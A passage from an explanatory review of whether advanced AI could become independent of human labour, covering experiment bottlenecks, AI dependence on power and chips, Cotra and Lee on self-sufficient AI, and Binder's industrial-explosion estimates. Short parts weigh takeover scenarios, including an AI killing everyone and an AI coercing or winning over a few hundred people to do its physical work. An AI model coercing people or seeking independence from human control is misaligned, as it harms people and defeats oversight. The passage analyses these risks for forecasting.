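| 40 designs, ten at a time | 13 days 16 hours | 12 days | 12% |
| 19 simulations and one real test | 3 days 20 hours | 3 days | 22% |

Most of the improvement comes from changing how the agent tests. Thinking speed matters more once the tests are fast. Testing in parallel takes ten workshops and twice as many pumps. The simulation helps only if it includes whatever makes a real pump noisy. If it leaves out a vibrating bracket, the real test fails, and the agent has to correct the simulation and wait another three days.

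Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that people can get around such delays. The project finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods and equipment. But it still took about 13 years, and even very good planners might have had to wait for some of that equipment.

Experiments can also hold up research that takes place entirely on computers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought concluded that the computing power needed for experiments would probably limit progress despite this 900-fold increase in thinking, but that AI could probably learn much more from each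 experiment.

### Power, chips and the people who maintain them

An AI system depends on electricity, cooling and replacement chips, all of which people provide. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* points out that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the power plants. A system that plans ahead therefore has a reason to keep people alive and working. This does not protect against a system that is reckless or misjudges its needs, or against smaller harms that don't interrupt the power supply.

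In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems might stop depending on humans. Cotra defines *self-sufficient AI* as AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain themselves and grow in number without human labour. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

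Lee's main reason is that physical technology takes a long time to spread even after it works. Six years before the discussion, he watched a simple wheeled robot deliver lunches on a university campus and concluded that such robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. A humanoid robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out wouldn't be worth buying. Many of the remaining human tasks are also in inconvenient places, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work still needs that person on site.

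Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because many workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this work, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. An AI that is capable enough could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the many smaller tasks that aren't worth automating one by one. She also thinks AI far more intelligent than people might invent small self-copying machines and never need humanoid robots.

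In an intermediate stage, AI would make the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces would follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots replace people, but it would still take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra thinks the number of people needed matters a great deal, because a system that needs millions depends on broad cooperation, while one that needs only hundreds could rely on people it had coerced or won over.

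### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all physical work, they could build more robots and factories. The *industrial explosion* is the very fast growth that might follow, because production would no longer depend on the number of human workers.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also control robots. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-pronged hook for a hand. Robots could also be cheap. If a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. This calculation leaves out repairs, which are Lee's main worry.

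To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder calculates how quickly machines can reproduce themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, from a longer series by Binder, gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules of energy to make and generates 10 a day. Its *payback time* is ten days. If all its energy goes into making more panels, and energy is the only cost, the number of panels can double at best every

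ln 2 × payback time ≈ 0.69 × 10 days ≈ 7 days

Industries depend on each other's products. Steel mills, for example, need machines made of steel. To account for this, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It replaces human labour with robots and computer chips in its model, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow.

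| What grows | Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy since 1900 | Human labour | 20–30 years |
| Fully automated economy | 2017 production methods | About 1 year |
| The same | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| The same | No fossil fuels | Nearly 2 years |
| Fully automated economy | Faster methods, some of them historical | 4–8 months |
| Solar power system alone | New design, abundant robot labour | 10 days to a month |

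The figure for the world economy comes from Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and the estimate of four to eight months comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*. Binder's other figures describe physical output, not its monetary value, because prices would change drastically.

Nearly all of these rates are maximums for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, the first doubling would take several years, because there are few robots and few machines for making them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

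The solar estimate is the most speculative. The panels would last only one year, to save material, and would need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. At such speeds, moving materials between factories can take longer than processing them. Binder also warns that robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains and may limit growth more than energy does.

Economic growth has sped up this much before. According to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, doubling times fell from about 250,000 years among foragers to 1,000 years with farming and 15 years with industry. Two earlier speedups are a small sample, but they show that today's growth rate is not a natural limit.

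*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also finds it plausible that the number of robots could double within months, even if the robots' own earnings paid for all the new ones. It compares robots to fruit flies, which multiply much faster, but notes that flies aren't constrained by property rights or planning approval. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such biological comparisons weak evidence. It says researchers should choose a specific technology, state what AI they are assuming, and estimate how long development would take. Binder's solar study is the only public example of this approach that Epoch AI knows of.

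### The weak-links objection

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect much slower growth because the tasks in an economy depend on one another. Suppose a heating company has two tasks, making radiators and fitting them. In a simple version of their model, its output is

1 / (1/making + 1/fitting)

If both tasks are at a level of 10, output is 5. If machines raise making to 1,000, output rises only to 9.9, and it can never exceed 10 however many radiators the machines make, because fitting is the *weak link*. The formula assumes that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing the other, which is true of making and fitting radiators but may not be true of every pair of tasks.

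If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. They describe their numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

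In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers.

Binder replies that workers could move to the tasks machines can't do. If machines did 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers who used to do them could all do the twentieth, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works for fitting radiators, which many people could learn, but less well for Lee's mine in Chile or a chip factory, where the remaining task needs someone in a particular place or with years of experience.

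Much of the disagreement is about when the industrial explosion could start. Binder assumes AI that can do nearly all physical work and calculates what follows, while Jones and Tonetti model how long automation will take to reach that point. Annual doubling could therefore follow full automation even if full automation is several decades away. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series, and a forum user who shared the interview commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

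Governments could also prevent or slow a robot economy. Binder thinks they would struggle to stop it permanently, because a country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbours, and some government would eventually allow them. But a robot economy needs land, mines and power lines, which are much harder to hide than software. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow adoption, such as safety rules and the need to reorganise work, apply especially to heavy industry.

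### Evidence that would favour each side

If an agent started a business and ran it for years without a company behind it, finding premises, hiring staff and covering its own losses, that would be strong evidence for the remote-worker argument. But if models learn to do nearly every remote job to a professional standard and AI-run businesses still need people to sign the lease and guarantee the wages, that would suggest that legal standing and trust were the real obstacles.

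To judge self-sufficiency, Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. Large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would change his mind even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If factories instead buy specialised robots and keep a person to load and repair them, he would expect people to remain essential. The most direct test of Binder's estimates would be whether factories that make robots and machine tools can run and repair themselves for months, and how long they take to produce their own replacements.

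Cotra would watch for better robot hands and for robots that cope with small changes in their surroundings. If general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also like someone to work out how many people today's AI systems depend on, from miners to power-plant engineers, and to track whether that number falls.
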